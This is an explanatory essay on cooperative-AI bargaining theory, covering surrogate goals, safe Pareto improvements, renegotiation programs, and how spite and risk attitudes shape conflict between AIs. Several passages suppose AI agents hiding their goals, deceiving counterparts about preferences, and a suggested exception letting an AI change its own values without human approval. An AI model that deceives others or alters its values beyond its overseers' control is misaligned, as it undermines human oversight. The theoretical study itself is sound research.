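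Threateners have to believe in the surrogate goal too. If Alice thinks it's a ruse, she will threaten the ads, and Bob will be no better off. Once the agent has the goal, it has a reason to hide it, since nobody can threaten a goal they don't know about. So it's easier to announce the change before making it, or to build the goal into an AI from the start. For the goal to be credible, Alice needs to learn that the agent minds the burning as much as the ads, but Bob doesn't need to know everything in *U*. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, think this would require the agent's decision-making to be highly transparent. They consider that unattainable when people make the decisions in their heads, but possible for AIs.

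Baumann's 2018 post *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* describes a conflict between credibility and non-interference. People learn what others value largely by watching what they do, such as how often they act to avoid death. An agent with a surrogate goal of preventing platinum spheres will appear not to care about them if it never acts on that goal. It could divert resources to preventing spheres to prove that it cares, but the surrogate goal would then interfere with its other goals. Threateners may also judge an agent by what similar agents care about. In a fistfight, people aim for the face because everyone dislikes being punched there. An opponent is unlikely to believe someone who claims to mind a light tap on the chest even more.

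### Keeping threats equally attractive

*Threatener-neutrality* is the requirement that depends most on *U*. It means that the surrogate goal makes threatening the agent neither more nor less attractive. Baumann wants to avoid making threats more profitable because that encourages extortion. Making them less profitable is also a problem, since threateners would then have a reason to punish agents for adopting the surrogate goal, and they would aim the punishment at the original goal.

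A neutral weight can stop being neutral as circumstances change. New mining technology might make platinum spheres cheap, or other industries might use up the platinum. Burning $100 avoids part of this problem, since it always costs Alice the same as $100 of ads. But if the price of ads halves, $100 buys twice as many and does $1,000 of damage. The agent then considers the burning only half as bad as the ads, so Alice goes back to threatening to run ads. If instead Bob's business shrinks until the ads could cost him only $250, the agent considers the burning twice as bad as the ads and will overpay to prevent it.

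Baumann's answer is a "surrogate goal function", which chooses a surrogate goal for each set of circumstances so that the surrogate is always as easy to threaten as the original goal. For Bob, the function might treat burning any sum as exactly as bad as the worst thing Alice could do to him with that sum. As with the sorting routine, a designer could write this down without knowing *U*, but the agent has to know *U* to apply it. To judge how bad burning $100 is, for example, the agent must work out the most effective way to hurt Bob with $100 and estimate the damage, and Alice must be able to reach roughly the same answer.

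In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld agreed that someone adopting a surrogate goal may not know how burdensome different threats would be for a threatener, and suggested leaving the calculation to the AI. The instruction could be as general as "adopt a surrogate goal in the way I would have liked you to". Baumann considered a similar idea but noted that nobody can threaten a goal that is still indeterminate. Unless threateners can work out what the AI would choose, they may threaten the original goal instead.

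The difficulty grows when many agents adopt surrogate goals. Suppose a woman and her relatives all want her to stay alive, so one death threat puts pressure on the whole family. If each of them adopts a different surrogate goal, a threat against one of these goals puts pressure on only one person, so a threatener may prefer the death threat. But if everyone in the world adopts the same surrogate goal, people may lose resources to threats that would otherwise have targeted strangers.

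Baumann therefore wants an *isometric* mapping from original goals to surrogate goals, meaning that any two agents' surrogates differ as much as their original goals do. To use it, each agent needs to know its own *U*, and all of them need to agree on the mapping. Some may be tempted to cheat by choosing a rarer surrogate that fewer people will threaten. A developer can't solve this problem by modifying a single AI.

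### When the two sides know different things

Even a designer who knows *U* perfectly may not know which goal the threatener would rather threaten. In his 2019 note on private information, Baumann writes θ<sub>O</sub> for the threatener's payoff from carrying out a threat against the original goal and θ<sub>S</sub> for its payoff from carrying out a threat against the surrogate. Only the threatener knows these payoffs, which might reflect damage to its reputation or the reactions of third parties. It threatens the surrogate if θ<sub>S</sub> is greater than θ<sub>O</sub>. A threatener that enjoys the harm itself would have a high θ<sub>O</sub> and would be harder to deflect to the surrogate.

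If *T* is the harm from a real threat and *p* is the chance that the threatener carries it out, the target gains

*p* × *T* × P(θ<sub>S</sub> > θ<sub>O</sub>)

by adopting the surrogate goal, where P means "the probability that". The target can raise this probability by making the surrogate cheaper to attack. But the threatener then has less to lose if bargaining fails, so it can hold out for more. Baumann estimates this cost with the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. The expected loss comes to

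½ × *α* × E[max(θ<sub>S</sub> − θ<sub>O</sub>, 0)],

where E means the average and *α*, between 0 and 1, measures how credible the threat is.

Suppose both payoffs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If their averages are equal, the surrogate attracts half of all threats, and the expected bargaining loss is 0.28*α*. To attract 92% of threats, the average payoff from attacking the surrogate has to be 2 higher, which raises the expected loss to 1.03*α*. Suppose also that the threatener carries out 5% of its threats and that *α* is 1, the worst case. If *T* is 100, attracting 92% of threats instead of half raises the gain from 2.5 to 4.6, while the loss rises by only 0.75. If *T* is 5, the gain is smaller than the loss in both cases. To choose well, the designer therefore has to know roughly how large *T* is, which depends on *U*.

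The threatener may also be unsure how strongly the agent would react to a threat against its surrogate goal. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals under uncertainty*, gives each goal a vulnerability score, *x*, and considers how the threatener's payoff depends on it. If the payoff is proportional to *x*, uncertainty makes no difference, and the surrogate only has to be slightly more vulnerable on average than the original goal. If the payoff is instead 1 − 1/*x*, the threatener can gain at most 1, however vulnerable the target is, but can lose much more by threatening a target that barely cares.

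Suppose the threatener knows that the original goal's vulnerability is 1, but thinks there is about a one-third chance that its best guess for the surrogate's vulnerability is wrong by a factor of more than 2.7 in either direction. With the lognormal distribution that Baumann uses, the threatener would prefer the surrogate only if the surrogate's average vulnerability were above 2.7. Making the agent that much easier to extort could be very harmful. Baumann says it isn't clear that real threateners have payoffs like this.

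### A policy that imitates a goal

The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 agenda on safe Pareto improvements proposes a version of surrogate goals in which the agent doesn't need a new goal. A *surrogate threat* is a threat to do something that would leave the threatener worse off but wouldn't affect the target's original goal. An agent is *concession-equivalent* if, for any demand, it is as likely to give in to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible threat against its original goal.

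The definition includes a cost ratio. At a ratio of 1.25, Bob's agent would respond to a threat to burn $80 as it would to a threat to spend $100 on ads. Alice would save $20 whenever she carried out her threat, which might compensate her for the risk that the agent isn't concession-equivalent. If she were certain that it was, a ratio barely above 1 would be enough.

Bob's agent wouldn't need to care about burning money in other situations. An agent that truly hated burnt money might try to freeze Alice's bank account or campaign for a law against burning cash. A concession-equivalent agent would do these things only for Bob's sake. In this form, the device looks much more like a bargaining disposition than a final goal.

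But something must make the agent follow the policy. Suppose Alice demands $200 and threatens to burn $100. Bob's agent would pay $200 to stop the ads, so the policy requires it to pay now. If the agent maximises *U* at each moment, it will notice that the burning does no harm and refuse. Alice will expect this and threaten the ads instead. This resembles Parfit's objection to Gauthier, since the agent benefits from having the disposition but loses by acting on it. An agent that really has *V* among its goals doesn't have this problem, because it wants to prevent the burning. However, Eliezer Yudkowsky has objected that such an agent would want to change its goals again.

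Baumann mentions that an agent could adopt the policy without adopting the new goal. An agent that uses *updateless decision theory* chooses the best policy across all the situations it might face, and follows it even when a different action would be better in the moment. If the policy that best serves *U* is to treat some harmless threats as real, the agent will do so without changing *U*. This makes concession equivalence a matter of decision theory, though the agent must still believe that threateners will recognise the policy and respond to it.

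The agent also has to know how it would respond to a real threat. When Alice threatens to burn money, it must work out which real threat she would have made, predict its own response, and respond the same way. It would pay $200 but not $300 to stop the ads, so it should do the same to stop the burning. Bob doesn't need to know this limit. Knowing that the burning is harmless must not change the agent's prediction. If the agent has no consistent way of responding to real threats, the policy has no response to copy.

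Oesterheld and colleagues, who built surrogate goals into language models, note that some threats have no obvious equivalent. Bob's agent could answer Alice's negative ads with positive ones, but it's unclear what the corresponding answer to burnt money would be. A threat against Bob might also draw in a third party who wouldn't care about burnt money. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* gives a similar example. A punch might knock someone unconscious and stop them fighting back, while a tap on the chest would not. For the tap to be fully equivalent, the person would have to behave as though it might have knocked them out.

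### Kovařík's objections and Oesterheld's replies

Vojta Kovařík's main objection, published in 2021, is that surrogate goals work fully as intended only if people otherwise behave as though surrogate goals didn't exist. But people have a reason to bargain harder when a failed negotiation would do less harm.

Kovařík illustrates this with bandits who ambush a merchant's caravan. If the bandits are armed, each side gets 3 if the caravan gives in and −2 if it resists. Now suppose the bandits leave their weapons at home, on the understanding that the caravan will respond as if they were armed. Each side then gets 4 if the caravan gives in, but if it resists, the merchant gets 9 and the bandits get −1. The merchant therefore has a reason to tell the caravan to resist. Even if no one plans this, resisting will spread if merchants whose caravans resist happen to earn more.

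The bandits give up banditry because they could earn 1 by farming. Kovařík then replaces them with rangers who keep the forest free of monsters. If the rangers leave too, the merchant has to stay at home and gets 0, when paying armed rangers would have been worth 3. The bandits or rangers could protect themselves by agreeing to disarm only if the merchant also commits to how often the caravan will resist. Kovařík doubts that people could make such a commitment credible, because it depends on what they would have done in a world where nobody had thought of surrogate goals.

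Oesterheld replied that he already knew about this problem and agreed that it was important. He said it would be a mistake to plan on giving an AI a surrogate goal in 20 years and make riskier decisions in the meantime because of that plan. But he thinks some situations avoid the problem. If an agent changes its own goals immediately, the new goals guide everything it does afterwards. Or two people in a dispute could each send a lawyer to negotiate, under contracts that pay the lawyers as though the surrogate harm were real. A client might beg the lawyer never to give in, but the lawyer would lose money by obeying. Oesterheld admitted that clients might respond by hiring more aggressive lawyers, though he doubted they could easily identify them.

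Kovařík also asked why people don't already use surrogate goals if they work so well. He guessed, with about 75% confidence, that they would turn out to be a new description of things people already do, such as shouting at each other instead of fighting. Oesterheld wasn't sure what this was supposed to imply for AIs, and said it was easy to construct fairly plausible cases in which the formal version would make a large difference.

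The Center on Long-Term Risk has since turned the main objection into a possible test, which it calls *foreknowledge independence*. An agent passes if it makes the same demands as it would have made had it known beforehand that the other side wouldn't take part in the arrangement. Whether an AI passes could depend on whether it adopts the surrogate goal before or after fixing its demands. If it adopts the goal first, it already has something to lose from surrogate threats when it decides what to demand. But if it fixes its demands first, knowing that the harm from threats will later fall on a surrogate goal, it can make reckless demands. Developers may therefore have to install surrogate goals before the AI makes any other bargaining commitments.

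## Renegotiation programs: a wrapper around any bargaining strategy

Giving an AI a surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement (SPI). Another kind leaves the AI's goals alone and changes only what happens when bargaining breaks down. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, use a definition broad enough for both. Let *p* be a list of strategies, one for each agent, and let *U<sub>i</sub>*(*p*) be agent *i*'s payoff when everyone follows the list. Let *f* be a rule that replaces each strategy with a new one. Then *f* is an SPI for a class of strategies *P* if

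*U<sub>i</sub>*(*f*(*p*)) ≥ *U<sub>i</sub>*(*p*) for every agent *i* and every *p* in *P*,

and at least one agent does strictly better for at least one *p*.

The improvement is safe because it has to hold for every *p*. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives an example in which someone can either let Alice and Bob play Chicken or give them $5 each. In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Which option is better for Alice and Bob depends on how they would play. If winning pays more than $5 and each expects the other to swerve, both will turn the money down. An SPI leaves both at least as well off however they would have played, so they don't first have to agree on how they would have played.

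### Two countries and a desert

Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced SPIs with a story about two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each parliament appoints a representative, Alice or Bob, who decides whether to demand the desert and whether to bring an army. Having an army is always better than not having one, because an armed country can invade an unarmed one. Both representatives will therefore bring armies, which leaves four possible outcomes (Aliceland's payoff comes first):

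| | Bob demands | Bob refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Alice demands | −3, −3 (war) | 2, 0 |
| Alice refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The parliaments can improve on this by publicly telling both representatives to leave the army at home and treat a clash of unarmed demands as though it were a war. Alice and Bob then face the same four payoffs as before, so they have no reason to bargain differently. But if both demand the desert, their countries actually get 1 each instead of −3. The instruction must apply only if both parliaments give it, because otherwise one country could send an army against an unarmed rival.

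Neither parliament has to estimate the chance of war, because each country gains 4 if both representatives would have demanded the desert, and nothing changes otherwise.

Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions about the representatives. First, they assume that representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and that removing such options doesn't affect how they play. Second, they assume that representatives play *isomorphic* games in the same way. Two games are isomorphic if renaming the options and rescaling each player's utilities turns one into the other. Rescaling here means multiplying a player's utilities by a positive number and adding a constant, which doesn't change the player's preferences, even between gambles.

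Sometimes only one side has to change its instructions. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two robots share a resource. Robot 1 always gains by trying to steal the resource, so Robot 2 guards it, which makes both robots less efficient. Robot 1's owner can commit Robot 1 to not stealing and adjust its payoffs so that it still chooses between projects as it would if the resource were guarded. Robot 2 then has no reason to guard the resource.

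### Inside a renegotiation program

In the desert story, each parliament has to trust a representative to bargain for it. DiGiovanni and colleagues start instead from whatever strategy an agent already has, and wrap a second procedure around it. Each agent submits a computer program that can read the other's program before acting. A *renegotiation program* contains the agent's original program, its "default", together with a rule for replacing outcomes with others that are at least as good for everyone. In simplified form:

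```
if the other program is not a renegotiation program:
    run my default against it
else:
    work out the outcome our two defaults would produce
    look up what each of us proposes instead of that outcome
    if the proposals match:
        do my part of the proposal
    else:
        do my part of the original outcome
```

The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 agenda gives an example in which A and B negotiate over the values of a successor AI. A demands a 50% share whatever happens. B demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. Suppose doomsday is worth −100 to each agent, and takeover attempts by both sides without the device are worth 30 to each, as in the fight over 100 units. Both agents wrap their strategies in renegotiation programs and propose replacing doomsday with the takeover attempts.

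Each program checks that the other is a renegotiation program. The demands add up to 130%, so the defaults would lead to doomsday. The proposals match, so A and B both attempt a takeover and B leaves the device alone. Each gets 30 instead of −100. A still demanded 50% and B still demanded 80%, so neither conceded anything. But they still fight, and each gets less than the 50 that an even split would have given them.

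If A alone had used a renegotiation program, it would have demanded 50% as before, and B would have triggered the device. The same would have happened if both had used one but proposed different replacements.

A more ambitious proposal would avoid the fighting as well. In a *simulated conflict*, agents bargain as they originally would have, but if bargaining fails they honour the result of a simulated war instead of waging a real one. The simplest version is a lottery in which each side's chance of winning is the same as in a real war. In the original dispute, A and B would toss a coin for all 100 units. The toss is worth 50 to each, compared with 30 for the fight. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions single combat as a historical precedent.

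A lottery can replace a war only if the loser cannot back out and both sides accept the odds. If A thinks it would win a real war 70% of the time and B thinks the chances are even, A may propose a 70:30 lottery and B a fair coin flip. The proposals then don't match, and the two sides fight.

### Why an agent would choose to use one

If everyone wraps their strategy, everyone does at least as well as before. But an agent might still decline to wrap its own for fear that a willingness to soften conflict will encourage the other side to push harder.

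DiGiovanni and colleagues answer this worry by going through the cases. Suppose A is about to submit some program and considers wrapping it first.

- If B's program isn't a renegotiation program, A's program runs its default, so A acts as it would have anyway.
- If B's program is one but the proposals differ, both sides stick to their defaults.
- If the proposals match, A gets something at least as good as the original outcome.

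A therefore can't lose by wrapping its program, as long as B doesn't react to the wrapper itself. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that each agent is certain that renegotiation "won't be punished" in this way, and argue that B has no obvious reason to treat two programs differently when both respond to B in the same way. They also assume that an indifferent agent will choose the wrapper.

The framework also makes the strong assumptions that each agent knows both sides' payoffs for every outcome, can read the other's program precisely, and commits to its own program independently.

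The agents also have to propose the same replacement, which can be as hard as the original negotiation. DiGiovanni and colleagues illustrate this with two AI assistants arranging a meeting for their principals. Slot 1 is worth 3 to Principal 1 and 1 to Principal 2. Slot 2 is worth 1 to Principal 1 and 3 to Principal 2. Slot 3 is worth 1 to each, and failing to meet is worth 0 to both. If the assistants insist on different slots, Assistant 1 might propose Slot 1 as the replacement and Assistant 2 might propose Slot 2, so they would still disagree.

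To solve this, each program offers a set of replacements, and the programs choose from the overlap. Assistant 1 can offer Slot 1, Slot 3 and any lottery between the two, all of which give Principal 2 exactly 1. Assistant 2 can offer Slot 2, Slot 3 and any lottery between those, all of which give Principal 1 exactly 1. Only Slot 3 is in both sets, so the principals meet then and get 1 each instead of 0.

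This offer carries little risk for Assistant 1. Nothing in it is better for Principal 2 than accepting Slot 1, so it shouldn't give Assistant 2 a reason to reject Slot 1. If Assistant 1 also offered Slot 2, Assistant 2 could withdraw everything else and get its favourite. Each set also has to depend on the other agent's program, because an assistant that always offered Slot 3 might end up with it even against an opponent that would have agreed to something better.

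The payoffs of 1 and 1 are an example of the *Pareto meet minimum*. An outcome is efficient if no alternative makes one agent better off without making another worse off. The Pareto meet minimum gives each agent its payoff in the efficient outcome it likes least. Here that outcome is Slot 2 for Principal 1 and Slot 1 for Principal 2, so each gets 1. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, each agent is willing to extend its offers in this way. When both do so, each gets at least its Pareto meet minimum, or its default payoff if that is higher. The proof also assumes that neither agent expects to be punished with worse offers for adding these outcomes to its own set, and that the rule for choosing from the overlap is sensible.

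This bound rules out only some conflicts. If A and B can divide 100 units however they like, the efficient outcome A likes least is the one where B takes everything, so A's bound is 0, and B's is 0 for the same reason. Doomsday, at −100 each, falls below the bound, so the theorem rules it out. An ordinary fight is worth 30 to each, so the theorem allows it, even though it destroys 40 units. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that the bound can't be raised in general, because agents with certain beliefs won't want to offer anything better.

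### Any strategy, but not any goal

Renegotiation programs come close to a modular add-on. The wrapper would work the same way whether B's default demanded 80% or 99%, or was a program that nobody understands. But the definition of an SPI requires only that *f* work for every *strategy* in the class, with the payoffs, *U*, held fixed.

Suppose B would rather have no successor AI than one with A's values. B might then prefer doomsday to takeover attempts that A could win. In that case, replacing doomsday with takeover attempts would make B worse off, even if B's default were the same as in the original example. So whether a given wrapper around a given strategy is an SPI can depend on B's goal.

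Some replacements suit a wide range of goals, such as "toss a coin for all 100 units instead of fighting". Each side is as likely to win as before, the winner gets 100 units instead of 60, and the loser gets nothing either way. Any agent that wants more units and doesn't care how many the other side gets will prefer the coin toss, including the gamblers with fourth-power utility, who couldn't agree on any split. A designer can therefore write this replacement without knowing what the AI wants the units for or its attitude to risk. But an AI that wanted the units destroyed would prefer the fight.

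A designer could cover more goals with a general instruction such as "propose something that we both like at least as much". As with the settlement rule discussed earlier, the agents would need to know about each other's preferences, but the designer wouldn't.

A version of Chicken in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) shows how much the players need to know. Each player gets −9 if both dare and 3 if both swerve. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. Player 2 can also concede, which gives Player 1 a payoff of 8 and Player 2 a payoff of 0, but Player 2 would never choose to.

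The players can agree to play a "token" game instead, in which their moves only determine which part of a contract applies. If Player 1 dares and Player 2 swerves in the token game, Player 2 must concede in the real game and Player 1 must pay it 3, so they get 5 and 3. If both dare, the contract makes them crash in the real game with a probability of 5/12 and swerve otherwise, so each gets −2 on average. The contract turns every original payoff *v* into *v*/2 + 2.5. This only rescales the payoffs, so the players should make the same choices as before, and neither ever does worse.

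Whoever writes this contract has to know the numbers, and the players need a currency that both of them value. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that if outsiders can also buy contracts that depend on the token game, SPIs exist in essentially every game that isn't *constant-sum*. In a constant-sum game, the payoffs always add up to the same total, so one player can gain only at the other's expense. Two agents are playing such a game if each wants only to get further ahead of the other.

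An agent may also hide its goals. If A misjudges B and proposes something that B dislikes, B won't have proposed it too, so the default outcome stands. With fixed strategies, the agents may therefore miss an opportunity through ignorance, but neither ends up worse off. But B may gain by deceiving A. It could pretend to prefer doomsday to an even contest and offer only a contest in which A starts with a handicap, and A may agree if it believes B. DiGiovanni and colleagues leave private information to later work, though they expect that programs that disclose information under agreed conditions could help.

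The wrapper does nothing if B likes conflict so much that it prefers doomsday to anything A would accept instead. But an agent may enjoy fighting and still want to survive, in which case removing the doomsday device would benefit both sides even if no settlement could stop the fight. Renegotiation is useless only when B's spite, or some other preference, outweighs every interest it shares with A.

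### When a softer landing changes the demands

The comparison so far is between the same strategies with and without a wrapper. But Kovařík's objection to surrogate goals applies here too, because agents who expect failed bargaining to be less harmful may put more aggressive strategies inside the wrapper.

Suppose that, without a wrapper, Assistant 2 would have accepted Slot 1 for fear of ending up with no meeting, giving Principal 1 a payoff of 3 and Principal 2 a payoff of 1. Once Slot 3 is a guaranteed fallback, Assistant 2 can insist on Slot 2 at no risk to Principal 2, who gets 3 if Assistant 1 gives in. If Assistant 1 doesn't give in, the principals meet in Slot 3. Principal 2 still gets 1, but Principal 1 gets 1 instead of 3.

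Lukas Finnveden pointed out this weakness in the 2024 program, and the Center on Long-Term Risk agrees that the program needs reworking. The proposed repair is for A to offer the fallback only if B doesn't bargain harder against agents who offer one. B would then lose the fallback by bargaining harder. The Center's researchers expect this to work but haven't yet confirmed it formally.

Private information gives B another way to take advantage of a fallback. In the earlier case, A is three quarters sure that B is weak and offers it 10 units, which only a weak B accepts. That offer is worth ¾ × 90 + ¼ × 30 = 75 to A. If a wrapper replaces any fight with a coin toss for all 100 units, the toss is worth 50 even to a weak B, so a weak B will refuse the 10 units too. A then gets only 50 on average, less than the 75 it would get without the wrapper.

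A counterpart therefore needs some assurance that its participation won't lead to higher demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk has two candidate conditions. The first, *participation independence*, requires an agent to make the same demands as it would if its counterpart weren't taking part in the SPI. The second, *foreknowledge independence*, is the test described earlier, which depends on what the agent would have demanded had it known this in advance.

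The weak B could violate either condition. If it checks whether A has a wrapper and refuses the 10 units only when A has one, it violates participation independence. If B can't check, it might commit to refusing because it expects A to have a wrapper. It then refuses whether or not A takes part, which satisfies participation independence but violates foreknowledge independence, because B would have accepted the 10 units if it had known that A wouldn't take part. If A has no wrapper, B's refusal leads to a real fight that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

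DiGiovanni and colleagues' basic renegotiation programs satisfy participation independence automatically, because the agents choose their defaults independently and a wrapper doesn't alter the default's demands. In their setting, participation independence is enough to make agents prefer SPIs, given their assumptions about punishment. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers the case for also requiring foreknowledge independence less clear. The main reason to require it is that an AI that satisfies it won't become more dangerous to agents who don't use SPIs.

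Foreknowledge independence is also harder to verify. A counterpart that can read an agent's program can see what demands the program will make, but may not be able to tell what the agent would have written under different expectations. The Center on Long-Term Risk is investigating whether surrogate goals could remove the need to verify such counterfactuals. If an AI made all its demands after adopting a surrogate goal, others might only have to verify the change of goal.

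The assumption that nobody punishes renegotiation may also be false. Agents who fear manipulation may rely on crude information about each other, such as whether a counterpart uses SPIs. An agent that doesn't use SPIs might then bargain harder against all those that do. Real agents also may not commit independently, since one may announce its commitment first to influence the other. In unpublished work, the Center's researchers found that the core of the 2024 argument doesn't seem to depend on independent commitments, but they want to check this more carefully.

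### The justification gap

Aliceland's parliament does better with the new instruction than by telling Alice to bargain as well as she can. But it could also order her to demand the desert with an army whatever happens, and announce the order before Bobbesia acts. If Bobbesia gave way, Aliceland would get 2. With the SPI, Aliceland would get only 1 if both representatives refrained, and nothing if only Bob made a demand. Oesterheld and Conitzer's proof doesn't show that the SPI is better than such an ultimatum.

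Oesterheld later described this as a gap in the theoretical justification for SPIs. An SPI makes *f*(*p*) at least as good as *p* for every *p* in the class *P*, but an agent might have a strategy outside *P* that it prefers to *f*(*p*).

One response is to find an SPI that works for any class of strategies, as DiGiovanni and colleagues try to do with renegotiation programs. Aliceland wouldn't have to choose between making an ultimatum and using an SPI, because it could keep the ultimatum as its default and wrap it in a renegotiation program. If Bobbesia gave in, Aliceland would still get 2. If Bobbesia had also issued a wrapped ultimatum, the two programs could replace the war with something less destructive.

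Oesterheld also discusses *decision factorization*, which separates the decision to adopt an SPI from decisions about how to bargain. Aliceland could adopt the SPI today and decide tomorrow whether to issue an ultimatum. Today it would only have to decide whether it wants failed bargaining to do less harm. This works if adopting the SPI doesn't affect what Aliceland decides tomorrow. But if making failure less harmful makes an ultimatum more tempting, the two decisions are no longer separate, and Bobbesia has a reason to object to Aliceland adopting the SPI.

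The order of decisions also matters to AI developers, who might rule out SPIs by accident. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines a developer that forbids its AI to change its own values without human approval. If a war between AIs then wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal, and the surviving AI couldn't adopt one. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult humans.

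## How values and beliefs decide whether restraint prevents conflict

A renegotiation program can help only if there is an outcome both sides prefer to the conflict they are heading for. Whether there is one depends on what the two sides want and believe. Suppose two AIs in the dispute over 100 units have the same restraint, with both following the rule "accept any settlement you prefer to fighting." A fight would destroy 40 units and give each side an even chance of winning the remaining 60.

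Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) uses a very similar example. Two people can split $100, or each can pay $20 for an even chance of winning all of it, so fighting is worth $30 to each. Fearon proved that some settlement always beats war for both sides if they recognise a single true probability that each will win, neither likes gambling, and they can divide whatever is at stake. He also assumed that neither side enjoys fighting for its own sake. All of these assumptions except divisibility are about the sides' beliefs and values, and an AI can violate any of those while following the rule exactly.

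### Returns to resources

Suppose *x* units are worth *x<sup>k</sup>* to an AI. If *k* is below 1, each further unit matters less than the one before, and the AI is cautious. If *k* is above 1, each further unit matters more, and the AI likes to gamble. A fight has an expected utility of ½ × 60<sup>*k*</sup>, so the smallest share that is as good as fighting is

60 × 0.5<sup>1/*k*</sup>.

| *k* | Smallest acceptable share | Shares of A that suit both, if A and B have the same *k* |
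|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 | 15 to 85 |
| 1 | 30 | 30 to 70 |
| 2 | 42.4 | 42.4 to 57.6 |
| 4 | 50.5 | None |

The bargaining range disappears when *k* reaches about 3.8, but only if both AIs are such gamblers. An AI with *k* = 4 can still settle with a linear one, which will let it have up to 70 units. A fight can't bring an AI more than 60 units, so even the most extreme gambler won't hold out for more. An AI with *k* below about 1.7 will settle for less than 40, so it can reach a deal with any gambler.

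Two AIs with *k* = 4 can still toss a coin for all 100 units, and each would accept even a 6.5% chance of winning them instead of fighting. Powell (2006) argues more generally in *War as a Commitment Problem* that a war over a prize is a lottery that destroys part of the prize, so both sides would do better with a lottery that has the same odds and destroys nothing, however much they like risk. He compares this to a contract dispute in which both parties prefer binding arbitration to an expensive trial.

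But the arbitration has to be binding, and Powell thinks making it binding is the real obstacle, as it was for the two countries that could draw lots for a holy site.

Whether the rule stops two such gamblers from fighting therefore depends partly on what the designer counted as a settlement. If only divisions count, the gamblers will obey the rule and still fight. If lotteries also count and something enforces the result, they will toss the coin instead.

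Fearon doubted that many national leaders were gamblers of this sort, though he named Hitler as a possible exception. He compared such leaders to compulsive gamblers, who accept one bet after another until they have lost everything. For the same reason, an AI that had survived many large gambles would be unlikely to have a taste for gambling, but a newly built AI might be facing its first.

### Spite

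Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, define spite as a final preference, at least under some conditions, for frustrating what others want. They describe two ways spite makes conflict more likely. A spiteful agent minds the destruction less because the other side loses too, and finds victory more rewarding because it leaves the other side with less.

Suppose each AI's utility is its own units minus *s* times the other's. With *s* = ½, an even split gives each AI a utility of 50 − 25 = 25, and a fight gives each 30 − 15 = 15. Fighting therefore leaves each AI 10 worse off than splitting, compared with 20 when *s* = 0.

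In general, a fight is worth 30 − 30*s*, and a share of *x* units is worth *x* − *s*(100 − *x*). The two are equal when

*x* = (30 + 70*s*) / (1 + *s*).

The smallest acceptable share is 30 units without spite, 38 when *s* is ¼, and 43.3 when *s* is ½. When *s* is 1 it is 50, so an even split is the only division both AIs would accept, and both are indifferent between that and fighting. When *s* is 2 it is 56.7, so both would rather fight than split evenly.

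A lottery doesn't help here. The utilities of two equally spiteful AIs add up to (1 − *s*)*T* no matter how they share *T* units. The total is therefore 100(1 − *s*) for any lottery over the full 100 units and 60(1 − *s*) for the fight. If *s* is greater than 1, both totals are negative and the lottery's is lower, so at least one AI must prefer the fight. The two could agree to destroy even more than the fight would. With *s* = 2, the fight is worth −30 to each, so both would rather burn all 100 units and get 0.

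The outcome is better when only one side is spiteful. If A's spite is *s* and B's is *t*, the bargaining range exists exactly when *s* × *t* is less than 1. So if B has no spite, some division will suit both sides however spiteful A is. But the range may be narrow. With *s* = 10, A wants at least 66.4 units and B won't give up more than 70, so a small misjudgement by either can start a fight.

Spite can also get an agent a better deal. If A's spite rises from 0 to 1 while B has none, A's smallest acceptable share rises from 30 to 50, so B has to offer more. Training might select for spite partly for this reason. Removing it could also have a downside, because others may offer worse deals to an AI they consider less spiteful. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be fairly small, because the other agents may not know how spiteful the AI is or may already have committed to a demand.

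Some agents are spiteful only towards a particular group, or only after someone wrongs them. For example, an AI might have no spite until someone offers it less than 40 units, which it takes as an insult, and then have *s* = 2. Before the offer, it would have preferred 35 units to a fight. But an offer of 35 raises the AI's minimum to 56.7, which makes the offer unacceptable. An AI with this goal could follow the rule peacefully for years and then go to war after one low offer, without ever breaking the rule.

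There is no division for the rule to accept between two gamblers or between two very spiteful AIs. The gamblers need a lottery and a way to enforce its result. But if the spiteful AIs have *s* × *t* above 1, no mechanism for sharing the 100 units will satisfy both, and someone would have to change what at least one of them wants.

### Risk and patience in dividing the gains

When a bargaining range does exist, values still affect who gets what. The rule covers what an AI should accept but not what it should offer. In the original example, any share for A between 30 and 70 would satisfy the rule.

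For two linear AIs, the Nash bargaining solution is an even split. If A is linear and B is cautious, with *k* = 0.5, it maximises the product of their gains over fighting,

(*x* − 30) × (√(100 − *x*) − 3.87),

where *x* is A's share, and gives A 60.4 units and B 39.6. Both sides used the same procedure and had the same chance of winning a fight, but B's caution cost it about 10 units.

Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, call it well known that an agent's opponents benefit when the agent becomes more risk-averse, but they show that this result depends on the theory of choice. Under Yaari's dual theory, an alternative to expected utility, risk aversion makes a difference only when the bargaining outcome is itself random.

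The result can also reverse if the sides can't divide the prize. Suppose A and B have to settle the dispute with a lottery for all 100 units. A will accept the lottery instead of fighting if its chance of winning is at least 30%, but B needs at least 38.7%. The Nash solution splits the remaining probability equally, so the cautious B gets the better odds, 54.4%. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022) notes that all the standard solutions favour the more cautious side in such cases.

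That paper also describes a case in which attitudes to risk stop mattering. Suppose each side's attitude to risk is private, but everyone knows that both sides prefer a fair coin toss to disagreement. Then any procedure that treats the sides alike and never wastes the prize has to be a fair coin toss. A designer who can't observe the AIs' goals could therefore install this procedure and lose nothing by not knowing how cautious they are. The designer would still need to know one fact about their values, that both prefer the toss to disagreement.

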